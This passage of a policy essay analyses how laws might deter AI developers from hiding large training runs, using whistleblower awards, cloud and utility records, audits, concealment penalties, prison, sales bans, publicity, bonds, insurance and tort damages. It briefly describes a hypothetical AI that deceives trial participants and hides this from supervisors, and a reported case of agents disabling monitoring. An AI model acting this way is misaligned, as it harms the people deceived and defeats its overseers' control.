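The larger problem for AI laws is that an award based on the penalty will be small if the penalty is small. The table uses the running example, in which the regulator proves half of the violations it learns about and collects four out of five fines.

| Penalty | Award of 10% to 30% | Average award, allowing for cases that fail |
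|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 to $300,000 | $40,000 to $120,000 |
| $10 million | $1 million to $3 million | $400,000 to $1.2 million |
| $600 million | $60 million to $180 million | $24 million to $72 million |

An SEC-style scheme pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million, so it would pay nothing for a single violation under SB 53, which caps the penalty at $1 million. Even $300,000, or 30 per cent of that cap, is little compared with what an AI researcher can lose. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage. For the average award to match a $2 million loss, the penalty would need to be about $17 million with a 30 per cent share,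 or $50 million with a 10 per cent share.

A legislature that won't raise the penalty could pay whistleblowers a fixed award instead. Suppose twenty people know about a hidden run, and an award of $5 million raises each one's chance of reporting it from 0.5 to 3 per cent. The chance that at least one of them reports it rises from about 10 to 46 per cent. The state would pay $5 million for a case that brings in $1 million, but it would also learn that a powerful model exists, and it would pay only if the tip proved correct. The EU has the highest penalty but is the least likely to share it with whistleblowers, because European regulators have generally opposed paying them at all.

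### Which insiders the law protects

Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation is cheaper and politically easier than rewarding them, but protection alone may not achieve much. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 affected how many frauds employees exposed. However, their data ended only two years after the law passed, and workers may have needed longer to trust it.

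The AI laws differ in whom they protect and what those people may report:

| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | Does this include a hidden run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of SB 53, or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Only if the run is that dangerous, or the developer has also broken SB 53 |
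| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | Yes |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill in the US Congress) | Current and former employees and contractors | Substantial and specific dangers, security weaknesses and breaches of federal AI law | Only if the run is dangerous, because no federal law requires notice of it |

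SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess catastrophic risk. An engineer who schedules the chips or pays the electricity bill is likely to know about a hidden run but wouldn't qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments. California's general whistleblower law protects all employees who report breaches of American law, but an employee in San Francisco who tells EU regulators about an unnotified model may have no protection under either statute.

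The EU's whistleblower rules cover the relevant violation, because the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The Commission has also had a channel for anonymous tips since November 2025. But the Directive works through member states' national laws, and it is doubtful how much these can help someone an American company fires in California.

The federal bill would fill part of this gap. Sayidali and colleagues consider its standard, a "substantial and specific" danger, much better suited to AI than SB 53's threshold of catastrophic risk. In June 2026, two senators proposed a version that would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to fast-track it in late September, but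 it was still pending in November. If Congress passed it together with a duty to disclose training runs, any employee who reported a hidden run would be reporting a breach of federal law and no longer have to show that the run was dangerous.

Illinois has taken a smaller step with SB 315, which from 2028 will prohibit retaliation and require large developers to set up internal channels for anonymous reports, according to National Law Review. Such a channel can alert managers to a problem they don't know about, but it is of little use if they ordered the run to be hidden.

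### Records that somebody else keeps

Detection can improve greatly when the information comes from a third party. In Denmark, employers and banks report most people's income directly to the tax authority. Henrik Kleven and colleagues worked with the authority on an experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers, published in 2011. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them, and the next year sent letters threatening an audit to a randomly chosen group. The audits found almost no evasion on income reported by third parties, but a substantial amount on self-reported income. Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income. Neither affected income reported by third parties, because there was hardly anything left to correct.

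The experiment suggests that Danes, who are rarely audited, pay their taxes mostly because they are unable to cheat rather than because they are unusually honest. If an employer has already reported a salary, a computer will catch a false return, so the probability of detection, p, is close to one whether or not an inspector looks at the file.

A cloud company is in a similar position to the Danish employer because it has its own billing records and normally gains nothing by helping a customer lie. In *Position*, a paper on taxing the use of AI, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose that cloud companies check developers' reports and pass the results to the government. They note that large cloud companies already collect data on whether customers are training models or running finished ones.

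Suppose every cloud company had to report customers with enough chips to cross a compute threshold. Suppose also that comparing these reports with developers' notices exposed 90 per cent of hidden runs on rented chips, and that the invoices helped the regulator prove 80 per cent of those cases. For rented chips, the reports would then work as well as the deeper audits, described earlier, of every developer. The value of p would be about 58 per cent, and the necessary fine would be about $70 million.

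Cloud companies might object that such reports would expose their customers' secrets and drive business abroad. The secrecy problem is manageable, since a report needs to contain only the customer's name, the number of chips and the period of use. The loss of business is a more serious problem for a small country than for the United States or the EU, because few cloud companies could afford to lose American or European customers.

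The arrangement fails when the cloud company and the developer are the same company, as at several of the largest AI laboratories. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to the combined company, but its report would be a self-report, and Danish taxpayers cheated on self-reports. For developers with their own chips, p would remain at 5 per cent, so the fine would still have to exceed $800 million. Some developers might buy chips to escape the reports, though $40 million would pay for only a small part of a data centre.

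A regulator can seek information from suppliers that have no stake in keeping a training run secret. A run of 10^26 operations in three months, on chips like Nvidia's H100, would use roughly 90,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, which the utility would meter. The chips' manufacturer knows who bought them. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. Nvidia did this to comply with export controls, but similar records could also help a regulator find data centres missing from its list.

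### Auditors whom the audited firm pays

Legislators can also require developers to hire outside auditors, which increases the number of people checking without adding to the public payroll. But an auditor who reports a problem risks losing the client. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors who exposed a client's fraud were more likely to lose that client than auditors who didn't.

The strongest evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, where certain factories had to choose and pay outside auditors to measure their pollution. These auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the system for a random half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second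 year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. The changes made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed, but a simple example suggests that the re-checks could matter a great deal. Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep it as a client for ten years. Exposing a hidden run would then cost the auditor $5 million. If the regulator re-checks one audit in ten, always discovers a cover-up and revokes the auditor's licence, which is worth $60 million, an auditor who keeps quiet loses $6 million on average and would do better to report the run. The regulator would need only two re-checks a year to keep the auditors of twenty developers honest. If the licence were worth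 only $20 million, the average loss would fall to $2 million and the auditor would do better to keep quiet.

Stricter duties for auditors may help too. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, auditors exposed 6 per cent of the frauds before the reforms that followed Enron and 24 per cent afterwards. Those reforms included a new standard that gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud. The scandals had probably also made auditors more careful, so the standard probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

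Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. Developers will publish redacted summaries, and the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General will receive the full reports. Auditors will check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, so they will have no particular reason to ask about a model that the developer never mentioned. To help detect hidden runs, the audits would have to account for all of the developer's computing.

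New York's current law leaves outside assessment almost entirely to the developer's discretion, as *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* points out. The proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would require annual audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). It would also cover any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models in three years, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Spending is a convenient test for enforcement because a company's financial auditors already check it. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that a draft bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require audits twice a year.

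The experiment in Gujarat suggests judging these proposals mainly by who chooses the auditor and who controls the fee. A New York bill published in May (New York State Senate, 2026) would bar a developer's affiliates from acting as its verifier. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the auditors in Gujarat weren't affiliates of the factories either. A bill that Anthropic has proposed to Congress would put independent evaluators under the Commerce Department, and Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that AI laboratories might pay their salaries. Developer funding need not be a problem if developers pay a compulsory levy into a common fund and the regulator assigns the evaluators, since no developer could then punish an evaluator by hiring another.

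Licensing auditors works less well when there are few of them. If only three firms could audit a frontier laboratory, a regulator might be as reluctant to revoke a firm's licence as a judge is to impose a ruinous fine.

### Separate penalties for concealment

To punish a hidden run, a regulator has to prove that the run took place and exceeded the threshold. It is much easier to prove that a company lacks a log that the law required it to keep. Suppose that developers must log all use of their chips. As before, the regulator audits one developer in four and collects four fines in five. Any auditor will notice that a log is missing, and suppose that the regulator can prove this nine times out of ten. The detection probability for a missing log is then

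0.25 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.18,

compared with 0.05 for the hidden run itself. If a missing log carries the same fine as a hidden run, a fine of just over $222 million is enough to stop the developer from hiding its run by keeping no log. It could still keep a false one, but a false log has to survive spot checks and agree with the electricity bill.

The fine for missing records has to match the fine for an undisclosed run. If it were $1 million, any developer with something to hide would get rid of its records. Matching the fines seems harsh on honest firms whose equipment fails, so a sensible rule would reserve the full fine for gaps large enough to conceal a run above the threshold. Firms have reason to keep some of these records anyway. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to write a memorandum recording whether the Act covers them and what they assumed about their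 computing. Such a memorandum protects a developer that made an honest mistake, and makes it harder for a developer to claim later that it did not know how large its run was.

Certification makes a particular person vouch for what the company files. RAISE Act 2.0 would require a senior officer to certify the developer's filings, PYMNTS reports. An officer who has to sign will want assurances from the people who ran the training, so more employees will have to either disclose a hidden run or lie about it. The signature itself may not make anyone more honest. Lisa Shu and colleagues reported in 2012 that people filled in forms more truthfully if they signed at the top instead of the bottom, but the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found signs of fabricated data.

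A certificate also covers only what the filing contains. New York's present filings don't list training runs, so an officer could truthfully certify every filing while the company hid a run. The law would need to require a complete list of runs and a signed statement that there is nothing else to report, so that leaving out a run would make the statement false. Illinois will prohibit material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk from January 2027, a year before most of its other duties begin. But a company that is never asked about its runs has no need to misrepresent them.

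Registration works similarly, since a regulator can prove that a company failed to register by checking the register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York may take action against developers that don't use its new portal, although a spokesperson wouldn't explain how. The state would still have to show that the company was a large frontier developer, which is easy for a famous laboratory but hard for one that has kept its training secret.

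If a developer can't account for some of its computing, the law could presume that the developer used it to train a model unless the developer shows otherwise. If this adverse presumption raised the regulator's chance of proving a case from 50 to 90 per cent in the running example, p would rise from 5 to 9 per cent and the necessary fine would fall from $800 million to about $444 million. The effect is limited because the presumption helps only after an auditor has visited and noticed the gap.

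Tax authorities do something similar when they estimate the income of a business that has kept no books. Under the tax on AI that Irwin and colleagues propose, a company would likewise pay a rate based on average use if nobody could verify how much its model was used. American courts can also tell jurors to assume that evidence a party deliberately destroyed would have hurt its case.

The main objection to presumptions is that regulators could punish an innocent company for poor bookkeeping. The risk is smaller if the company can rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as cloud invoices, power readings or results from the experiments that used the chips. Lawyers may also argue that a company shouldn't have to help prove the case against itself. In the United States, companies can't refuse to produce business records on that ground. EU law protects a company from having to admit an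 infringement, but not from having to hand over documents that it already holds. In Europe, a duty to keep a log is therefore easier to defend legally than a question that a company could answer only by admitting an infringement.

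## What can deter when fines cannot be raised?

Better detection lowers the fine needed to deter a violation, but a developer with its own data centre and discreet staff may still have only a 5 per cent chance of being caught, and under SB 53 California could fine it at most $1 million per violation. A cap on fines doesn't limit what the developer would lose if it couldn't sell its products for a month, or what an executive would lose by going to prison, so these sanctions can deter when the largest lawful fine can't. They also harm society far more than a fine does, because a sales ban takes useful products away from customers and a prison sentence takes years of someone's life at the state's expense.

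### Fines first, then prison

Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, work out the order in which a state should use these sanctions. In their model, an offender faces a fine, F, and a prison term of X years, and dislikes each year in prison as much as losing a dollars. He offends if

G > p × (F + aX).

Suppose the state imprisons offenders who could still pay a larger fine, and they find a year in prison as bad as a $2 million fine. The state could cut a year from the sentence and add $2 million to the fine. The expected sanction would stay the same, so the same people would offend. But each convicted offender would keep a year of freedom, the public would receive his $2 million, and the state would save the cost of imprisoning him for that year. Since this exchange always leaves society better off, the state should raise the fine to its limit before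 it sends anyone to prison.

In this proof, the offender's wealth limits the fine, whereas a legal cap is a limit that legislators can raise. SB 53's $1 million cap is far below what a large developer could pay, so the proof supports raising the cap before turning to prison. Sanctions that cost more to impose, such as prison, make sense when a constitution or a political bargain rules out the higher fine, or when the violator has too little money to pay it.

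A sanction such as prison does no damage if the threat alone makes people comply. Polinsky and Shavell show in their later survey that when the state catches every violator and punishes only those who fall short of a clear standard, a long enough sentence makes everyone comply, so no one is imprisoned. A duty to notify is a fairly clear standard. But when the state catches only one violator in twenty, some people will take the risk, and the state then has to imprison those it catches.

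### What managers fear

The penalty clauses of the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide for fines on companies but no prison terms. A legislature might want to add prison terms for executives, because an executive whose career depends on one company has more to fear than shareholders with stakes in many, and gains much less from the violation than the company does.

Suppose hiding the run earns the manager in charge a $200,000 bonus, and she would give up $5 million to avoid a year in prison. Imprisoning her doesn't depend on collecting money, so her chance of punishment is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 per cent. The expected cost to her of a one-year sentence is therefore $312,500, and an eight-month sentence would be enough to outweigh the bonus. A fine would have to exceed $800 million to deter the company.

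The advantage is smaller for people who own much of the company. A founder with a 5 per cent stake gains $2 million from the hidden run, and if she felt the same about prison as the manager, the sentence would have to exceed six years. Polinsky and Shavell assume that rich people lose more from a year in prison because they give up more income, so a shorter sentence might deter her. Criminal courts also require stronger evidence. If prosecutors could prove only one case in five instead of one in two, the manager's chance of punishment would fall to 2.5 per cent, and deterring her would take a prison sentence of more than nineteen months.

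Fining a manager personally costs society less than imprisoning her, but the company can reimburse her unless the law forbids it. The company could also pay her more for risking prison, but it would have to do so discreetly because the payment would be evidence against both of them.

The punishment may easily fall on the wrong person. If the board sets an impossible deadline, an executive cuts the safety budget, and a junior lawyer then fails to send the notice, prosecutors will probably find it easiest to convict the lawyer, who left the clearest written record. A company that expects this can assign filing to someone who knows very little, while senior managers protect themselves by not asking questions. Requiring a senior officer to certify the filings, as RAISE Act 2.0 would, puts the risk on someone with the power to stop the run. The officer should have a defence if she made proper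 inquiries and her staff lied to her. Polinsky and Shavell's survey supports this defence, finding that rules based on fault work better than strict liability when the sanction is prison.

Individual liability could also help with detection. If five managers each faced prison and the law promised immunity to the first to report, as in cartel cases, each might report for fear that another would do so first.

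### Losing the right to sell

The AI Act already contains a harsher sanction than its fines. The Commission can request that a provider restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). In September 2026, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could do so "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

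Article 93 is poorly suited to deterring hidden runs. It applies to the model itself, and a developer that uses the model only in-house has no sales to lose. To deter that developer, a ban would have to cover its other products, which would probably require a new law. The penalty for ignoring a request under Article 93 is also capped at the Act's usual maximum fine, so a provider with a very profitable model might prefer to keep selling it and pay the fine.

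Suppose that a new law allowed a regulator to stop all of the invented developer's sales for 30 days instead of fining it. The developer's revenue is $20 billion a year, or about $1.64 billion in 30 days. Assume a margin of 50 per cent, so that each dollar of lost sales reduces profit by 50 cents. The ban then costs the developer about $822 million. The regulator doesn't have to collect this money, but it must carry out the ban. If it does so in four out of five proven cases, p remains 5 per cent.

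No single regulator can stop sales worldwide, so the table also includes an EU-only ban, assuming the developer earns a quarter of its revenue there.

| Sanction | Cost to the developer if it is imposed | Expected cost, with p at 5% | Outweighs the $40 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum EU fine | $600 million | $30 million | No |
| 30-day ban in the EU, no fine | $205 million | $10 million | No |
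| 30-day worldwide ban, no fine | $822 million | $41 million | Just |
| Maximum EU fine and 30-day ban in the EU | $805 million | $40.3 million | Just |

The last row follows Polinsky and Shavell's order: it uses the cheaper sanction up to its limit, then the costlier one to make up the shortfall. This deters about as well as the worldwide ban while interrupting a quarter of the sales. Both results depend heavily on the margin. At 30 per cent, the worldwide ban would cost the developer $493 million and wouldn't deter it. But the cost would be higher if customers who switched to a rival during the ban never came back, as might happen.

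A worldwide ban would also hurt the developer's customers, who have done nothing wrong and may include hospitals. If they value the products at 20 per cent more than they pay, the ban would cost them about $329 million, not counting any disruption, unless they can switch to something as good. A regulator that expects them to complain may settle for a weaker penalty. If it imposed the worldwide ban in only half of proven cases, the developer's expected cost would fall to about $26 million, and the developer would hide the run. Extending the ban to 47 days would make up for this in theory, but the regulator would be even more reluctant to impose it.

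The EU's procedure can stop short of a ban at many points. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office may evaluate a model itself. Before asking for any measure, it may open a "structured dialogue", during which *Article 93* lets a provider offer commitments. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect. A unit of that size can study a few models closely, but a developer with a large legal department could reasonably expect to settle.

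A smaller sanction may deter more if the regulator is more willing to use it. For example, the regulator could bar the developer from signing up new customers for a few months, while a hospital already using its software could keep running it. Legislators could also make a short suspension automatic once concealment is proven, so that the regulator would have to justify lifting it.

American courts can issue an injunction ordering a company to change its conduct, as California has asked a court to do with OpenAI. A company that defies an injunction is in contempt of court, and the judge can impose fines that grow every day until it obeys, even if the fine for the original violation was capped. An injunction comes too late to remove the gain from the first hidden run, but it can make a second one harder to hide by placing an independent monitor inside the company.

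Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it trains. Revoking the licence of a company that sells only AI could destroy it, so the threat is severe, but it is hard to believe that a regulator would carry it out. The Chicago motel with bedbugs could have lost its licence, and it still rented out 190 rooms. Licences may help more with detection. If cloud companies and chip sellers were allowed to supply large clusters only to licensed developers, an unlicensed developer would have to deceive its suppliers as well as the regulator. A licensed developer could still hide one run among others.

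### Publicity

The best evidence on a sanction other than a fine comes from workplace safety. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) each year inspects fewer than one in a hundred of the workplaces that it and its state counterparts cover. In 2009 it adopted a common policy of issuing a press release when the penalties from an inspection reached a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to measure the effect of publicity.

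A workplace with penalties of $41,000 was much like one with penalties of $39,000, but it was far more likely to appear in the local newspaper. OSHA had not announced this cutoff, so employers were unlikely to have deliberately kept their penalties just below it. Johnson therefore compared what happened at other employers in the same sector within five kilometres of workplaces on either side of the cutoff. Inspectors had visited and fined both kinds of workplace, so the difference shows what publicity adds to a fine.

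Johnson (2017), an earlier draft of the published article, reports that a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at these neighbours, a fall of 73 per cent. Accidents serious enough to prompt an inspection also became less common. According to the published article, OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Slides from Johnson (2022) report that employers up to 50 kilometres away improved about three-quarters as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them.

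The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The draft put the equivalent number of inspections at 40 or more, not 210. OSHA also didn't publicise every penalty above the cutoff, so Johnson had to scale up the difference between the two sides. The appendix to *Regulation by Shaming* reports that, before this scaling, crossing the cutoff reduced neighbours' violations by 0.43 from an average of 2.29, or about 19 per cent, with a standard error of 0.25. The reduction was similar two to three years later.

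Employers seem to have feared their workers' reaction more than their customers'. *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that violations fell where unions were strong, but that employers did not improve where unions were weak. AI researchers rarely belong to unions, but the best of them can leave for a rival within weeks, which gives them similar power. It is less clear whether they would use it, because a hidden training run mostly endangers other people, whereas a missing guard rail endangers the employer's own workers.

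Publicity may also add less deterrence in an industry this prominent. A small factory might never hear of its neighbour's fine without a press release, but frontier laboratories would hear about one another's fines anyway. The regulator can still choose how much detail to publish and whether to name the managers involved. It should publish only after it has proved the case, because it can't take back a mistaken accusation the way it can refund a mistaken fine.

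### Payment in advance

A regulator can avoid having to collect a penalty by requiring a bond, a deposit that the developer forfeits if the regulator proves a violation. This solves the judgment-proof problem up to the amount of the bond, and it removes collection, the last link in the chain of detection. In the running example, p rises from 5 to 6.25 per cent, so the penalty has to exceed $640 million instead of $800 million.

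A bond can also make hiding more attractive. Suppose the developer could earn 10 per cent a year on the $640 million and the regulator pays it 4 per cent. The bond then costs the developer about $38 million a year. If the law requires a bond only from developers that declare a large run, a developer that hides its run avoids this cost as well as the safety work. If the bond is held for one year, the gain from hiding rises to about $78 million. Because the developer has deposited nothing, the regulator again has to rely on collecting a fine, which must now exceed about $1.57 billion. The law should therefore require a bond from every company with enough chips for a large run, whether or not it declares one.

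Even then, an ordinary bond has no effect on a violation that nobody discovers, because the developer gets its deposit back. The regulator could instead return the money only when the developer has accounted for how it used its chips. A developer that failed to do so would lose the bond even if nobody suspected a hidden run. As with the presumption against missing records, this would also penalize honest companies with poor logs.

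Compulsory insurance brings in a private company with its own money at stake. According to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurers can reduce harm by monitoring customers, charging more for worse risks, making cover conditional on safety practices and paying for safety research. But insurance weakens the customer's reason to be careful, and some insurers have encouraged customers to comply only superficially or hide information to avoid liability. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks the benefits could outweigh these drawbacks for catastrophic risks from frontier models if the law required narrow cover from a specialised insurer. Developers could own that insurer jointly, but no developer could use an insurer it owned alone.

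An insurer can set premiums only for models it knows about. It has some reason to look for others, since it might have to pay for the damage they cause, but it could instead refuse to cover undisclosed models. A developer that hid a run would then have no insurance for that model but would also pay no premium for it. If no accident follows, the insurer also loses nothing when a developer fails to give notice.

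The same problem affects the scheme in Trout (2024), *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, which would have the government insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers. Developers above a compute threshold would pay a fee for each training run, based on its compute and on experts' estimates of the risk. The fee's main attraction is that it makes developers take the danger into account before any harm occurs. But if the fee for the invented developer's run were $10 million, the developer would gain $50 million by hiding the run, and the fine would have to exceed $1 billion to deter this. Government backing can also leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits, as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns.

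### Damages for a near miss

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil would rely mainly on lawsuits. Ordinary damages can't make a developer pay for a catastrophe, because the bill would bankrupt it and the courts might no longer be working. Weil therefore proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a far worse one.

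In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It deceives and pressures people into taking part and conceals this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would then receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

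This differs from the multiplier principle, although both can produce damages far above the harm. If every victim in the example sued and won, p would be 1 and the multiplier principle would call for $10 million. Weil's extra $2 billion would still be due, because it covers a different harm that nobody could compensate if it happened. Both adjustments can apply at once, so if only half of such cases reached court, the total would double to about $4 billion.

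This proposal also depends on a probability much like p, because the developer pays only if its system causes a smaller harm first. Suppose one dangerous system in ten gives such a warning. If punitive damages equal the risk, a developer that imposes a $2 billion risk expects to pay $200 million. The damages would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to match the risk. Weil accepts that the proposal works badly if warnings are rare.

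Liability for harm would do little about a hidden model that stays inside the company and harms no one, but it could reduce the gain from hiding. Skipping $30 million of safety work costs a developer more than it saves if the work would have lowered expected damages by more than $30 million, even if no regulator ever learns of the run.

Trout raises several objections in a 2024 paper. Punitive damages on this scale would be unprecedented and might violate due process. (The ratio in the example is 200 to 1, far above the single-digit ratios that the Supreme Court prefers.) Smaller harms that reliably signal a larger danger may be hard to identify, and courts' estimates of the danger would vary widely. A developer might also conclude that spending on good lawyers would protect it more reliably than spending on safety. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risks, and have to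 do so before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury at least knows how the system failed.

Another objection is that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that this could happen. He would set damages according to how closely the two risks are correlated, so that developers would pay most for accidents whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely. That is sensible, but juries would have to estimate one more quantity that nobody knows how to measure.

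Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would use liability mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives, partly because case law develops slowly and some developers may ignore the risk of a lawsuit. To address these problems, Weil would have legislators write the rules in advance and require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy the insurance nor show that it had enough capital could not deploy the model. Trout also favours compulsory insurance, but in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) he would limit developers' liability, as American law does for nuclear power stations. Weil objects that engineers know how to make a reactor safe but not a very capable AI system, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves.

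### The side effects of severe sanctions

A severe sanction also frightens people who obey the law. Suppose an honest developer sees a 1 per cent chance that a regulator will misjudge its compute and wrongly impose the 30-day worldwide ban. Its expected loss is about $8 million, so it may abandon a useful project that would earn less than that. A manager who faces prison has even more reason to be cautious, because she bears the whole punishment and receives little of the project's value. Severe sanctions are therefore safest when they are reserved for deliberate concealment and disputes over how to count operations are handled with ordinary fines.

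Developers can also move. The profit that a company earns in a country limits what a sales ban there can cost it. On the earlier assumptions, the invented developer earns $2.5 billion a year in profit in the EU and wouldn't leave to avoid a sanction that costs it $40 million on average. A country that provides 0.1 per cent of its revenue accounts for only $10 million of profit a year, and could lose the developer by threatening it. Moving a training run is easier than giving up a market, so a sanction should depend on where the developer sells, not where it trains. The threat of prison is also weaker against executives who neither live nor travel within the courts' reach.

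Severe sanctions may do the most harm by discouraging voluntary disclosure. California's complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications. The Associated Press reports that the Attorney General cited the company's October disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Courts need such evidence, but lawyers at other laboratories will have noticed that it was used against OpenAI, and some will advise their clients to publish less.

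The invented developer would have the same reason to keep quiet about a run it had already hidden. If confessing automatically triggered a 30-day worldwide ban, it would cost the developer $822 million, while silence would cost about $41 million on average. A legislature that wants confessions has to extend the discount for self-reporting to the ban. It also has to protect the managers from prison, since they decide whether the company confesses.
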